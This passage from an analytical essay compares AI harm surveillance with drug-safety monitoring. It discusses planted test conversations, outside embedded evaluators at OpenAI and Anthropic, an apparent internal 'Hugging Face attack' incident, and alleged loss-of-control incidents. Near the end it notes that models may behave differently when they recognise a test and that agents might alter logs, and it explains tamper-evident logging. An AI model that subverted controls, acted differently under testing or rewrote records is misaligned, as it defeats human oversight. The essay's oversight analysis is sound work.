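| Reported | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by monitoring | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| On both lists | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The formula still gives 583, although the lists missed 660 incidents instead of 343. Applying it to each group separately gives about 98 conspicuous harms and 675 subtle ones. The total of 773 is closer to the truth, but the estimate for subtle harms depends on just four incidents that appear on both lists. No such adjustment helps with harms that neither source can detect. If criminals had also used the system for 10,000 voice-cloning frauds that nobody traced to it, the pooled estimate would still be 583.

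Lists that draw on the same source are especially unsuitable. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news stories, so an incident in one is likely to be in the other, and their overlap mostly reflects what journalists cover. Duplicates are also a problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general accounts.

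Failing to match a report to the right conversation instead raises the estimate. If staff missed 5 of the 20 matches, it would rise from 583 to about 765. A report button inside the chatbot could prevent many of these errors by attaching the conversation's identifier to each report, but it wouldn't help match a report that a relative makes outside the chatbot.

### Testing monitors with known answers

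A developer can measure a monitor's sensitivity directly by mixing invented harmful conversations in with real ones. If the monitor flags 150 of 200 invented cases, its sensitivity for harms of that kind is about 75 per cent, plus or minus 6 points. If the reviewers don't know which cases are invented, the test also shows whether they act on an alarm. Not acting on an alarm was one of OpenAI's failures before the attack on Hugging Face.

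The result applies only to harms that resemble the test cases. Someone other than the monitor's designers should therefore write the cases and keep some secret, so that engineers can't tune the monitor to pass them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has had METR stress-test its monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment.

Negative controls, which researchers use to find bias in studies of health records, could also reveal false alarms in AI monitoring. For example, changing the colour of the app's buttons should not change how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If a developer looked at 40 such changes and its method signalled a rise in dangerous advice after 10 of them, the false-alarm rate would be 25 per cent, and any signal after a real update would deserve little trust.

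A developer should also decide before a release what it will count and what result will trigger an investigation. Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to record how many false alarms and missed harms they will tolerate, and to recalibrate monitors on a schedule and after major changes. This is sensible, but it lets developers set their own limits. A company could follow the guideline while choosing to tolerate missing half of all dangerous advice, so an outside body should at least see the limits before the results arrive. Recalibration can also make earlier and later results hard to compare, which a developer can avoid by running the old and new settings side by side for a few weeks.

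Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders try to confirm or refute a company's own safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Suppose reviewers search 30,000 transcripts with a method that catches 75 per cent of attempts, and find none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 22,500, or 1 in 7,500. Testing claims also leaves out harms the company has made no claim about, and open-ended reports from users and staff remain the better way to learn of those.

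### The usage figures developers would have to share

A single total for usage isn't enough. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a month, 10 million of them about medicines, and gives dangerous advice in 40 of those. The rate is 0.04 per million conversations overall, but 4 per million conversations about medicines. If new use by programmers then doubles the total, the overall rate halves even though the advice about medicines is as dangerous as before.

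For most purposes, a regulator would need these figures each week:

- users and conversations for each version of the model
- conversations by broad type of use, such as health, money, programming or companionship
- users by age group, where the developer knows or can estimate age
- use through other companies' products as well as the developer's own
- the share of all this activity that monitors scanned

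Age matters because an average can hide a problem among young users. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the widely reported suicides in which families blame a chatbot involve teenagers. Character AI, which is popular with teenagers, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, so a rising risk there would barely change a figure for all chatbots. For agents, the number of tasks or actions would be more informative than the number of conversations, since one agent can work for hours on a single instruction.

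### Who sets the question and who holds the logs

When the FDA or the CDC suspects that a drug or vaccine causes harm, it chooses what to look for, and insurers or health systems search their records. None of these organisations made the product. For its own product, an AI developer usually holds the logs, defines the categories of harm, runs the search and decides what to publish.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | What outsiders see | Main weakness |
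|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's query, run inside the company | The regulator | Counts | The company decides what to log and runs the search |
| Outside audit | The auditor and the company | Documents, written answers and interviews | The auditor depends on what the company provides |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator, within a scope the company accepts | Some internal systems, data and staff | The company can narrow or end the access |

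A regulator's query could work much as queries do in Sentinel. The regulator might ask how many answers last month recommended more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, broken down by model version. The company would run the query and return the counts, and the conversations would never leave its computers. The regulator could plant test conversations through ordinary accounts and check that the counts included them.

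The regulator would also need people who can write such queries and interpret the results. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, but no standing system for querying AI logs appears to exist anywhere.

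Audits already take place. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An audit like this can expose weak reasoning in a company's report, but is less likely to reveal an incident the company hasn't noticed.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model (OpenAI's did not).

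### What companies have put in place

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine.

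Accenture is still in an awkward position because Anthropic will pay for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits with their own money are in a stronger position. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

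OpenAI began with a set of principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but without a firm deadline it could also delay bad news. On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

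- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert controls and whether anyone would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
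- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This goes well beyond the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The assessors can see some of the same training data, source code and monitoring systems as the company's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak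 to people it has not already approved.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and often approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The objection is fair, though Apollo Research's terms contain some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo, calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits essential.

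Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Employees who notice a problem are spontaneous reporters, and fear makes them less likely to report, as it does with doctors.

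The larger gap is that none of the four assessors has the job of counting how often ChatGPT gives members of the public dangerous advice, since the first assessments, according to OpenAI, focus on models during training and internal use. Outsiders still have only what the company chooses to publish about those harms.

Even the number of serious internal incidents is in dispute. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Outsiders can't check that number, or any lower number OpenAI might give, without the logs.

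### Privacy and trade secrets

Chatbot conversations can be as private as medical notes, and removing users' names may not hide their identities. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible, but acknowledge that this conflicts with keeping enough detail to trace an incident. For example, a developer that deletes conversations after a month protects its users' privacy but also destroys the evidence for a harm that appears after two months.

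Returning only counts avoids most of the problem, except for rare harms, where a count of one in a small town may identify someone. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to each count. In a common version, if each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε at 0.1, the noise is about 14. That makes no practical difference to a count of 20,000, but it would hide a cluster like the six clotting cases that led to the pause in Janssen vaccinations. For small clusters, a few authorised investigators need to see the underlying records, as vaccine-safety staff do when they request medical charts.

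Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work would help attackers, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Every outsider with access to such information could leak it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

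These are reasons to control who sees the data, but they don't justify letting only the company examine it. Usage figures need even less protection than training methods. OpenAI regularly announces how many people use ChatGPT. A breakdown by type of use might help a competitor, but a regulator could receive it in confidence and publish rates after a delay.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

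Alan Balendran and colleagues, in *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance*, recommend five practices for medical AI: studies after approval, case reports, a standard vocabulary, investigation of causes, and clear information for doctors and patients about known harms. They make a good case for combining reports with logs. A log records each step the software took, but may not show that the clinic was short of staff or that another device supplied a bad image. Their practical suggestions are uneven, however. They propose using GitHub, a site for programmers, to report problems that involve no sensitive data, but few patients would think to look there.

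Testing for causes is safer with AI systems than with drugs. Restarting a suspect drug can put a patient at risk, but an engineer can give a saved copy of a model the same request 1,000 times without endangering anyone, then repeat the test with one component removed. These tests can show why the model gave dangerous advice, but not whether the advice caused an overdose.

Balendran and colleagues also list differences between drugs and AI. They overstate one of them, that studying medical AI raises more privacy problems because it requires access to health records, while drug-safety studies use data with patients' identities removed. The Vaccine Safety Datalink and parts of Sentinel use health records too. Other differences are more serious.

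**Models change quickly.** Regulators can study a drug for decades, but the flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for less than a week. Large numbers of users make up for such a short period when a harm is common and immediate, but not when it takes a year to develop, by which time a person may have used a dozen versions. Developers should record the version with every conversation, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend, and keep old versions for testing. Analysts could then compare people by how long they used each version, although people who used the same versions at the same time would be hard to separate.

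European drug information lists side effects by frequency, from "very common" (at least 1 in 10 people) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). Balendran and colleagues want a similar table for each medical AI system. This would suit a program that reads one kind of scan, provided someone reported how many scans it had read. A chatbot has many uses and would need a separate table for each important one, and any list of its uses would be incomplete.

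**AI has no shared vocabulary like MedDRA for classifying harms.** Technical change can make any of the competing schemes obsolete. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". A sensible compromise is to agree on a short list of outcomes that change slowly, such as death, injury and financial loss, and keep the original accounts so that analysts can reclassify them later.

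**There may be no comparable unexposed group.** When most people use AI, those who don't will differ from them in age, income and much else. A staged rollout can provide a comparison between versions if the developer chooses at random who gets the new one first. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a week on the old version, and the new version doubles the risk. With a million users in each group, the developer would expect 20 cases in a week on the new version and 10 on the old, and a standard test would miss the difference more than half the time. With five million in each group, the expected counts would be 100 and 50, and the test would almost always detect the difference.

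Such a comparison reveals only differences between versions, so if both make users equally lonely, they will look equally safe. The developer also has to measure harm, whereas OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o measured only approval. To detect harms that occur after a conversation, a developer could borrow from v-safe and ask a random sample of users in each group, a week later, whether they followed the advice and what happened.

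**Some models behave differently when they recognise a test**, whereas a tablet has the same effect whether or not anyone is studying it. Planted conversations partly avoid this problem because they are already written when the monitor reads them, so the model that supposedly wrote them can't adapt. A live model can adapt during a test, so evaluators should also examine what it did in ordinary use.

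Agents might also alter the records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any change is detectable. One way is to save a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that an altered entry no longer matches the stored codes. The codes have to be kept where the agent can't rewrite them. This would expose a changed entry but not an action that was never logged, which someone would have to discover from its effects.
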